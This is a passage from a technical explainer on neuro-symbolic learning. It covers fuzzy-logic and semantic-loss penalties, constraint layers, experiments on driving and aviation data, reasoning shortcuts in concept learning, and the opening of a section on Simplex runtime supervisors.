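If the penalty acted alone for many steps, the three formulas would produce different outputs. The minimum would push green to 0 and leave red at 0.8. The Łukasiewicz penalty would disappear once red reached 0.55 and green reached 0.45. Under the product, small steps keep r² − g² constant, so red would fall to 0.39 as green reached 0, and the network would output neither colour.

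The ordinary loss also acts on the scores. If annotators labelled the light red, it raises the red score and lowers the green score. On an unlabelled image, only the penalty acts, and it depends only on the scores. If the light was really green, the minimum lowers the correct label's score.

To handle many rules, Giunchiglia and colleagues add up how far each one falls short of being true and multiply the sum by a weight α. A large α penalizes violations heavily, but a network can still reach a lower total loss by breaking a few rules and fitting the labels better. The penalty also applies only to the training images, so the network may break the rules on new ones.

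### Which fuzzy formulas train well

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined which formulas give a network a useful gradient. Many of them, including some of the most popular, do not.

The problem is clearest when a rule has to hold for every object in a set of images, because this amounts to a long AND. The Łukasiewicz AND of n statements has a nonzero gradient on only 1/n! of all possible combinations of scores, which is half of them for two statements and less than 1% for five. Everywhere else the result is 0, so training gets no signal when the rules are badly broken.

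The minimum always has a gradient, but only the statement with the lowest score receives it. For the rule "all ravens are black", that statement may be about a raven painted red, and the network would then learn only from the one case in which the rule is false.

The logarithm of the product works well because its gradient with respect to a statement's score x is 1/x. The gradient is 10 for a statement that is true to degree 0.1, but only about 1.1 for one that is true to degree 0.9.

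IF-THEN rules are more difficult because a violation can be repaired in two ways. If the rule is that ravens are black and a network labels an object as a raven but not as black, the correction can raise the score for "black" or lower the score for "raven". Lowering "raven" is usually right, since most things that are not black are not ravens. But one standard formula, the Gödel implication, only raises "black".

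Another formula, the Reichenbach implication, computes the truth of "IF a THEN c" as 1 − a + ac. Training with it raises c in proportion to a and lowers a in proportion to 1 − c. This is sensible when one of the scores is clearly right. But van Krieken and colleagues show that a network that starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end with 0.3 and 1. The initial "raven" score would have helped push "black" to 1, even though the network no longer classifies the object as a raven.

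Their best experimental results came from combining formulas from different t-norms, though these combinations no longer satisfied the usual laws of logic. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), which presents the same line of analysis, favours the logarithm of the product for "every" and the Reichenbach implication for IF-THEN. It also calls for a proper experimental comparison of methods for bringing logic into training.

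Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, use such formulas to train a network on a whole set of rules. The method represents each object as a list of numbers, and neural networks compute the degree to which statements such as "this is a chair" are true of it. Fuzzy formulas combine these degrees into a degree of truth for each rule, which training raises by adjusting the networks.

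Van Krieken and colleagues work through a case with the rule "every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest". The network gives these scores:

- Object 1 is a chair: 0.9.
- Object 2 is part of object 1: 0.95.
- Object 2 is a cushion: 0.5.
- Object 2 is an armrest: 0.1.

With the product and Reichenbach formulas, the rule is true of this pair to degree 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62. The largest gradient, 0.77, raises the score for "object 2 is a cushion", which is the correction a person would probably make. The gradient for "armrest" is 0.43. If object 2 were really a bag on the chair, the mistake would be the 0.95 score for "part of", but training would mostly change the other scores.

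### Semantic loss

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the scores as probabilities instead of degrees of truth. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, on the assumption that the labels are independent. For the light with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, three combinations satisfy the rule:

- red only: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- green only: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
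- neither: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

They add up to 0.44, so the loss is −ln(0.44) ≈ 0.82. The push on red is 0.7/0.44 ≈ 1.6 and the push on green is 0.8/0.44 ≈ 1.8. Their ratio is the same as with the product penalty, but the pushes grow much faster as the violation becomes more certain. If both scores are 0.99, each push is about 50, compared with about 1 under the product penalty.

Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, mention that semantic loss also has the advantage of not depending on how a rule is written. If the rule about red and green appears twice in one formula, joined by AND, the product penalty rises from 0.56 to 0.81, although the meaning hasn't changed. Semantic loss stays at 0.82 because the same three combinations still satisfy the rule.

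The independence assumption is less convincing. Suppose the sun is low and the network can't distinguish red from green, so it scores both at 0.5. Semantic loss treats the scores as independent, so it counts a 25% chance that the light is both colours and pushes both scores down. But the scores may only reflect reasonable uncertainty about which colour the light is. Calculating the loss exactly can also be very slow, because the calculation has to account for every combination of labels that satisfies the rules.

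### How a constraint layer works

For the same light, a simple constraint layer keeps red at 0.8 and caps green at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two scores can never add up to more than 1, so they can't both be above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 or higher, the rule holds for every image, including images unlike any in the training data. With a threshold of 0.1, the network would still assign both labels to this light.

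If the light was green, the output is consistent but wrong. The result also depends on the order of the labels. A layer that starts with green keeps it at 0.7 and caps red at 0.3, and the car drives on. Starting with red is safer, since stopping at a green light usually does less harm than driving through a red one.

A layer for many rules has to avoid dead ends, in which the earlier labels leave no permitted value for a later one. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, handle this in two stages. Suppose the layer decides whether an object is crossing, then whether its hazard lights are on, and finally what kind of agent it is. There are two rules:

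- IF it is crossing, THEN it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.
- IF its hazard lights are on, THEN it is a motor vehicle.

Before the network goes into use, a program works backwards from the last decision. It finds that no agent fits an object that is crossing with its hazard lights on, so it adds a rule against that combination. When the network runs, the layer goes through the decisions in order and picks the highest-scoring value that the rules still permit, and the added rules ensure that there is always at least one.

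If the value with the highest score is not permitted, the layer also adjusts the scores so that the permitted value ranks first. In one of the team's examples, a shape has to be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer averages the scores of yellow and the top colour, then moves the two slightly apart, so yellow gets 0.405 and the other colour 0.395. The third score stays at 0.2. The new scores still show that the decision was close.

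Because the layer never revises an earlier decision, a weak early score can override a strong later one. If the network gives "crossing" 0.51 and "car" 0.95, the layer accepts "crossing" and then has to label the car as a pedestrian or a cyclist. A solver, a program that searches all the permitted combinations for the best one, could drop "crossing" instead, but the search can take much longer.

### What happened on the driving videos

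Giunchiglia and colleagues tested the penalty, a solver, and both together on their six models. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a predicted box only if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%, or 75% in the stricter version. The table shows the results for RCGRU, the most accurate of the six at the 50% threshold.

| Version of RCGRU | Predictions that break a rule | Accuracy, 50% overlap | Accuracy, 75% overlap |
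|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | At least 92% | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | No significant reduction | 31.78 | 17.26 |
| Solver, fewest labels changed | 0% | 30.56 | 15.97 |
| Solver, reliable labels kept | 0% | 30.78 | 16.03 |
| Penalty and solver (reliable labels kept) | 0% | 31.81 | 17.27 |

The penalty made the network slightly more accurate but did not reduce its constraint violations, while the solver reduced violations without improving accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who would use a penalty for safety, since a penalty is meant to reduce violations.

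The solver that changed as few labels as possible lowered the accuracy of all six models. In the traffic-light example, removing red and removing green each take one change, so this solver ranks them equally. The better version, which never lowered accuracy, puts a higher penalty on changing a label that the network usually gets right and scores confidently.

The gains from the penalty are small, and the comparison is biased towards the constrained models because the team reports the best of three penalty weights and the best of nine thresholds, while the plain network had only one try. The penalty also lowered accuracy in some cases. For the RCLSTM model at 75% overlap, all three t-norms did worse than no penalty.

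Stoian and colleagues later trained RCGRU on different shares of the labelled data. Their accuracy scores, at 50% overlap, come from the validation videos.

| Share of labels used | No penalty | Minimum | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
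| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The rules helped most when labels were scarce, presumably because they supplied some of the missing information. The product t-norm barely helped here, although its gradients are more sensible in theory. But when the team added unlabelled images and switched on the penalty only after a warm-up period, the product t-norm did best, scoring 27.24 with 10% of the labels. No t-norm was best in every setting, so a designer has to try several.

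The study reports no violation counts, so it can't show whether the more accurate networks also obeyed the rules more often.

### Fewer violations in aviation reports

A penalty can reduce violations considerably. In *NASP-T*, Al Machot and Al Machot (2025) trained language networks to sort reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System into problem categories. Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff submit these reports voluntarily, and one report can belong to several categories.

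Each rule has the form "IF engine failure THEN emergency landing" and a weight for how reliable it is. The penalty is this weight multiplied by the amount by which the condition's score exceeds the conclusion's. If engine failure scores 0.9, emergency landing scores 0.4 and the rule's weight is 0.85, the penalty is 0.85 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.425. Another setting controls how much all the penalties count in training.

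The table shows results on 7,077 test reports. F1 combines the share of assigned categories that are correct with the share of true categories the network finds. Micro-F1 pools all categories, while macro-F1 weights rare and common categories equally.

| Network | Penalty strength | Violations | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 323 | 0.632 | 0.589 |
| DistilBERT | 0.1 | 332 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
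| DistilBERT | 0.5 | 101 | 0.630 | 0.589 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9 | 44 | 0.632 | 0.588 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | None | 1,159 | 0.506 | 0.448 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.1 | 797 | 0.548 | 0.487 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.067 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.073 |

A strong penalty removed 86% of DistilBERT's violations without reducing its accuracy. It removed all violations in the larger DeBERTa-v3 but made that network nearly useless. A network can satisfy every IF-THEN rule by never reporting the condition or by always reporting the conclusion, so a violation count is only informative alongside an accuracy figure.

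The rules are questionable. Al Machot and Al Machot derived many of them from how often categories occur together in the training reports, and added others from knowledge of aviation. An engine failure often leads to an emergency landing, but if the crew restarted the engine and carried on, the correct categories for that report violate the rule linking the two.

The training data contain the same mistake. Wherever a report had the condition but not the conclusion, the pair added a copy with the conclusion filled in. The network then trained on the same text with both the original categories and categories that contradict them. These copies probably don't explain the drop in violations, since DistilBERT also trained on them at a penalty strength of 0.1 and its violations did not fall. But recording landings that never happened makes a safety database worse, even if it makes the records consistent.

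### Valid routes that are not the best routes

Konathala and colleagues tested their constraint layer on maps from the video game Warcraft II. Given an image of a map, a network has to mark the route with the lowest total weight between opposite corners. A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal, and optimal if no other route has a lower total weight.

| Method | 12×12 map: valid | 12×12 map: optimal | 30×30 map: valid | 30×30 map: optimal |
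|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+, an older constraint layer | 100% | 74.2% | Ran out of time | Ran out of time |
| New layer in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| New layer in use only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| New layer in both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

With the new layer, every route on the large maps was valid, but about 88% were not optimal. This may still be an improvement for a vehicle, since a longer route is usually better than one with a gap in it.

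Nearly all of the benefit came from applying the layer when the network was in use. A network trained with the layer performed about the same as the plain network once the layer was removed. Engineers can therefore add such a layer to a trained network without retraining it.

The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, in which a network estimates how difficult each square is to cross and an ordinary route-finding program computes the route with the lowest total difficulty, which is always valid. Konathala and colleagues exclude such methods because they set the task up differently, but an engineer who needs a route would have no reason to do so.

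On Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits, a neural solver with the layer completed 66% of boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best other method. Most of this advantage disappeared when an exact logic program then checked and finished the boards, which brought the figures to 84.7% and 81.0%. With a fine-tuned language model as the neural solver, the final figures were 81.8% and 80.0%.

The team also had networks add up as many as 1,024 handwritten digits. The layer guarantees that the total matches the digits the network has read. But even a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would misread at least one digit in 99.4% of 1,024-digit sums.

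### Can a network learn the rules by itself?

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, tested older constraint layers on artificial tasks in which they could vary the number of rules. They compared a plain network with three alternatives:

- CCN+, which moves each score into the range that the rules allow.
- A solver that finds the permitted output with the fewest changes.
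- A sequential network, which predicts the labels one after another and takes the earlier ones into account. It received no rules.

An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

| Rules per label | Violations, plain | Violations, sequential | Accuracy gain, CCN+ | Accuracy gain, solver | Accuracy gain, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
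| 3 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

CCN+ and the solver both guarantee that the output satisfies the rules. CCN+ had little effect on accuracy, with gains or losses within or close to the margin of error. The sequential network was the most accurate and broke very few rules. In the traffic-light example, it would learn from the data that "green" never follows "red".

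This weakens the case for using rules to improve accuracy, especially where data are plentiful. With two rules per label, the solver's gain fell from 5.3 points with 80 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000. The 0.0% result on test examples doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rules on a new input. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver to the sequential network, which would combine its accuracy with a guarantee.

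The solver's results may be somewhat better than they would be on real labels, which aren't produced by a solver. One of the team's two ways of generating data is to correct inconsistent examples with the same kind of solver, so the right answers may resemble what a solver would produce.

### Too many rules, conflicting rules and wrong rules

Both penalties and layers can require too many computing resources as the number of rules grows. Stoian and colleagues estimate that a standard t-norm penalty for the driving data would need more than 100 GiB of graphics memory, more than any single card of the time had. On their 24 GiB card, it could handle at most 40 of the 243 rules. The standard method stores an entry for every combination of box, rule and label, although most rules contain only two of the 41 labels. By storing only the labels that occur in each rule, the team fitted all 243 rules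 into less than 25 GiB.

The computing time a constraint layer needs depends more on how its rules are linked than on how many there are. In Konathala and colleagues' method, the preparation time can grow in proportion to k^(w+1), where k is the number of values a decision can take and w is the largest number of earlier decisions that any one decision depends on. With yes-or-no labels, this factor is 64 if w is 5 and about 2 billion if w is 30. Solvers have a similar worst case, but the one Giunchiglia and colleagues used needed at most about a millisecond per prediction.

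Numerical limits require a different kind of layer. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits on weighted sums of a network's outputs. These limits can change with the input, such as a minimum brake pressure that rises with the closing speed. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) combines numerical limits with IF-THEN rules, but its guarantee holds only when some output satisfies all of them together.

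That condition can fail on the road if, for example, one rule requires braking at 5 m/s² or more when the gap is short and another forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² on ice. No output satisfies both rules on an icy road with a short gap. A penalty would produce a compromise that nobody chose, and a layer would have no valid output to return. The preparation stage in Konathala and colleagues' method reports rules that can never hold together, but these two rules conflict only in some situations. Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver to check that every possible input has at least one permitted output. An engineer could run the same check before deployment and then decide which rule should take priority.

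Such checks cannot detect a false rule that is consistent with the others. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every labelled box in their videos satisfied. Because some of the labels were wrong, this removed at least one sensible rule, that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once. The same filter can also keep a false rule if the videos contain no counterexample. Under one of the 243 rules, anything pushing an object is a pedestrian. If a van pushes a broken-down car off the road, a constraint layer that enforces this rule will always either omit the pushing label or label the van a pedestrian.

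## Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

A constraint layer makes a network's outputs agree with the rules, but in many systems the rules refer to concepts that nobody has labelled. The network identifies concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and the rules derive the action from them. Developers usually train such a system on the correct actions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network can then learn what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which it identifies the wrong concepts but still gets every action right.

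### Two bits and four readings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives a very small example. A network reads two images, one at a time, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. A rule then computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training examples contain the images and the XOR, but not the individual bits.

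The network can read a single image in four ways:

| Reading of each image | Answer for 0, 0 | Answer for 0, 1 | Answer for 1, 0 | Answer for 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped (0 as 1, 1 as 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training rules out the last two readings because they give wrong answers for the mixed pairs. The swapped reading gives the right answer for every pair, so no amount of data on answers can distinguish it from the correct reading.

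Partial confidence doesn't distinguish the two readings either. Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 1 and the second a 20% chance. The probability that the bits differ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A network with the swapped reading gives 10% and 80%, and the result is again 0.74. Both networks have the same loss, so the reading a network learns depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

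Whether training corrects a swapped reading depends heavily on the rule. If the rule added the bits instead, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 would turn 0 + 0 into 2, a wrong answer that training would correct.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The best-known example in this literature is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so testing its actions doesn't reveal the error.

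Now suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance. A new rule allows the ambulance to cross a red light in an emergency, as long as nobody is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. The rule is sensible and the program applies it correctly, but the network's "red light" output doesn't mean what the rule's author thought it meant.

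A main attraction of written rules is that people can change one without retraining the network, but a shortcut makes this unsafe. Marconato and colleagues accept in their overview that a shortcut is harmless if the rule stays the same and people need only accurate actions that comply with the rules.

### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts in an image and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A reading α turns the true concepts into the ones that the network reports. It gets every training answer right if

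β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that meet this condition, minus one for the correct reading. The formula assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It covers only readings that always treat the same concepts in the same way. If at least two such readings meet the condition, a network can also mix them, so the number of possible shortcuts becomes infinite.

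The table applies the formula to some rules over two yes-or-no concepts, when the training data contain all four combinations.

| Rule | Readings that fit if the network takes in both concepts together | Readings that fit if one network reads each concept separately |
|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 16 | 2 |
| a OR b | 27 | 1 |
| a + b | 4 | 1 |
| 2a + b | 1 | 1 |

The driving rule is an OR, so a car must stop for a pedestrian, a red light or both. The network can report any of these three combinations in place of any other and still get the right answer, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings. Reading each concept separately would solve the problem, but this suits digits in separate images better than pedestrians and traffic lights in one street scene. The rule 2a + b has no shortcuts because each combination of a and b gives a different answer.

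The formula depends on four things that a developer can change: the rules, the training data, the quantity that training optimizes, and the design of the network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a program that counts the solutions before anyone trains a network. For the XOR of three bits, it finds 24 solutions when the data cover every combination and 192 when they contain a single example. The program doesn't work on the suite's one dataset of real driving images, which doesn't meet the formula's assumptions.

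A developer may only need to know whether any shortcuts exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a search for a second interpretation of the concepts that satisfies the same constraints. A quick test is to swap two concept values. If every answer stays right, there is a shortcut, but there may still be one even if some answers become wrong.

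### How often networks take shortcuts

A shortcut may exist without any network learning it, so in 2023 Marconato and colleagues also ran experiments with semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer. For each method, they collected 30 networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly on data covering every combination of concepts.

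Every network learned a shortcut on the XOR of three bits. On the sum of two handwritten digits, 83% of networks trained with semantic loss learned one, as did 97% with DeepProbLog and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. No network learned a shortcut on either task when the design forced it to read each bit or digit separately.

The XOR result may depend on the odd number of bits. If the same network reads all three bits, swapping 0 and 1 changes all of them and reverses the answer, so training rules out the swap. With two bits, as in the first example, the swap would leave the answer unchanged, so training would not rule it out.

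Reading each digit separately also fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. Suppose the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the data. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one. A few well-chosen examples can help more than thousands of further images of the same two sums.

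### Adding labels for concepts

The most direct remedy is to tell the network what some of the concepts are. Marconato and colleagues tried this on sums of digits, training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with only even digits and half with only odd ones. The table gives the networks' F1 scores for recognising the digits, out of 100. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often, and reconstruction, explained below, requires it to redraw the image.

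| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Scores on the sums were between 76 and 99.5 throughout. With no remedy, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98 on the sums while misreading almost every digit. No single remedy worked well for any method, and even with all three together, the semantic loss method scored below 50 on the digits.

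The team also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions.

| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained on concept labels, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. The lower action score is acceptable if people intend to rely on the concepts, but a developer who looks only at actions would choose the version with poor concepts. Shortcuts don't explain all the errors, because even the network that learned directly from concept labels scored only about 60. Some of the labels were poor, especially those needed for left turns.

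Labels are expensive, and a partial set may not be enough, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still use a shortcut on the others. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA give about 2.1 million combinations, though the rules exclude some, and the dataset has only 16,082 training images.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce the number of labels needed by using prototypes, a few labelled examples of each concept. The network compares a new image with them and picks the closest concept. This can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every image, but the proof assumes that each concept's images form a separate cluster inside the network. Images of pedestrians may not form such a cluster, because pedestrians can be distant, half hidden or on bicycles.

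*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (2026) labels the concepts in 1% to 15% of the data, then passes the concepts to a separate reasoning program. The method was competitive in accuracy with systems trained as a whole, but its test images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects, which are much easier to separate into concepts than street scenes.

### Adding tasks or rules

Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can be as effective as labels. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, suppose the network also has to get the products right. Only 4 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and only 2 and 3 have a sum of 5 and a product of 6. Adding the products reduces the 60 readings to 4.

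The network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because addition and multiplication give the same result in either order. Marconato and colleagues wrongly state in their overview that only the correct reading remains. One more training pair, 5 and 3, is enough to determine all four digits.

In a 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues gave networks three pairs of digits. Networks that learned only the sums had concept scores of 0, and those that learned only the products scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98 with all three methods. Learning both requires a second set of answers, and the second task has to separate the concepts that the first one confuses. A second driving task would help if the car should react differently to pedestrians and red lights, but not if both still mean "stop".

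A developer can also add a rule, such as that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule when someone crosses at a green light. Adding a rule takes little effort and needs no labels, but the network could still satisfy it by also failing to report the green light. In arithmetic, there may be no sensible rule to add.

### Reconstructing the image

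A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts the first network outputs and some information about style, such as handwriting. If the first network labels both 2 and 3 as 1, the second doesn't have enough information to draw the right digit. Training therefore pushes the first network to distinguish between concepts.

Reconstruction doesn't push the network towards the right names. In the two-bit example, the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 1. If a network reads both bits together, reconstruction reduces the 16 readings for XOR to 4. For the driving rule, it reduces 27 readings to 6, one of which swaps pedestrians and red lights.

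Reconstruction needs no labels, but it makes the system larger and harder to train. The results with even and odd digits show that it may achieve little on its own. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw than digits, and may require someone to mark where each object is. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that both reconstruction and entropy penalties fail on the harder tasks in Bortolotti and colleagues' suite.

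### Making the network admit uncertainty

If the data can't settle what a concept means, the network should at least be uncertain about it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti et al., 2024) tries to achieve this without concept labels. The method trains several networks in turn. Each has to get the answers right, but training also rewards it for predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. The system then averages their concept predictions. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights, another classifies red lights as pedestrians, and all of them agree on green lights, the average is uncertain about the first two concepts and confident about the third.

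Several networks are necessary because a single network usually gives each concept its own independent probability. In the two-bit example, the best response to images of 0 and 1 is a 50% chance of "0, 1" and a 50% chance of "1, 0", since either gives the right XOR. A network that independently gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1 also puts 25% on "0, 0" and 25% on "1, 1", so it gives the correct XOR only a 50% chance. Averaging the predictions of two networks, one for each reading, still gives the right XOR.

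The team measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. One test used sums of the digits 0 to 4, with pairs chosen so that only the meaning of 0 was certain. The networks got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits.

| Calibration error for concepts | Before | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 69% | 37% |
| Digits, semantic loss | 71% | 38% |
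| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 70% | 36% |
| BDD-OIA, all concepts jointly | 84% | 58% |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for going forward or stopping | 75% | 14% |

This is a large improvement, but an error of 37% is still too high to trust the stated confidence as it is. The method also can't detect a mistake that all of its networks share. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the team found that 5 to 10 were enough.

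Perhaps the best use of this uncertainty is to decide which concepts people should label. On a task with coloured shapes, labelling the objects BEARS was least certain about raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Choosing objects at random, or by an ordinary network's uncertainty, reached only about 75%.

### Changing the rule in a simulated city

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance problem directly, using computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained five kinds of system on the ordinary rules, then tested them under rules with an exception for emergencies. One was a concept bottleneck network, which predicts concepts and learns how to combine them. It therefore needs some concept labels, and was given about 700. Another used CLIP, an older model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, to preprocess the images for a network that then learned the actions.

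| System | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) | Actions under the ambulance rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

All five systems scored lower under the new rules. Coping with new rules is supposed to be one of the advantages of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but they lost 18 and 10 points. The ordinary network lost much more, but the network using CLIP lost only 9 and had the highest score under the new rules, so this test doesn't support the idea that written rules are the best way to handle such a change.

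The concept scores for the last two systems are less reliable than the others. These networks don't output concepts, so the scores rely on estimates from the networks' internal activity, and the estimation can add errors.

### Can pretrained models supply the concepts?

A newer option is to ask a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. The model learned the word from how people use it, not from a rule about stopping. If developers don't change its weights, its concept of a pedestrian can't shift to fit the rule. It can still miss a pedestrian, but that is an ordinary recognition error that should show up when the car fails to stop.

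This advantage can disappear if developers train the model further on final answers. In another of Bortolotti and colleagues' tests, where the task was to judge whether pictures of coloured shapes fit a pattern, the network using CLIP scored 99 on the answers but only 32 on the concepts. Today's models are far more capable than CLIP, so these scores reveal little about how well they recognise objects, but greater capability doesn't remove the ambiguity in the training data.

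*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses vision-language models to supply concepts to small symbolic programs. Across its datasets, this improved average results by up to 13.5% over the same models alone. The gain is in the final answers, which can be right even if the concepts are wrong, as the XOR example shows.

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the concepts themselves. One model proposes concepts from the training images, and a language model combines them into rules. For each new image, another model estimates how strongly each concept is present before the rules are applied. This check is sensible, but the model performing it can also make mistakes. Developers could also use such models to label concepts cheaply, though Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that these models sometimes get even basic concepts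 wrong.

### What a rule trace can show

When a system with the driving shortcut stops the car for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there was a red light and that cars must stop at red lights. This trace accurately records the rule the program used but describes the scene incorrectly, and it may persuade people more than no explanation would.

In MYCIN, the 1970s medical program, the trace for a fact such as the gram stain ended in a physician's own answer. In a neuro-symbolic system, the trace for "red light" ends in a number from a network, and "red light" is only the name that a designer gave to that number. (Names in hand-written programs can mislead in the same way.)

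Formal proofs have the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops when the network classifies something as a pedestrian doesn't cover pedestrians that the network misclassifies as red lights.

A readable trace is therefore good evidence of how the rules led to an action, but it explains the action only if the concepts are right. People have to check the concepts by comparing those the network reports with labelled images, which takes far fewer labels than training does. If a network reports a pedestrian in all of 300 randomly chosen images that contain one, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. The test images should include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, since a network that confuses the two can look correct when both are present. The result applies only to scenes like those in the sample, so a developer who moves the network from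 a car to an ambulance should repeat the check.

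## Rule-based supervisors that can override a network

Runtime supervisors replace a network's unsafe actions before they take effect, and they come in two main designs. In a Simplex architecture, a switch hands control from the network to a second, simpler controller. In shielding, a program works out which actions are safe in each situation and blocks the rest. Both designs' guarantees, like the proofs discussed earlier, depend on correct measurements and a correct model of the world.

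### Two controllers and a switch

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. Their design has three parts:

- **A high-performance controller,** here a neural network, which normally runs the machine.
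- **A safe controller,** which is simple enough for engineers to analyse. It may do no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- **A safety monitor,** which decides which of the two is in charge.

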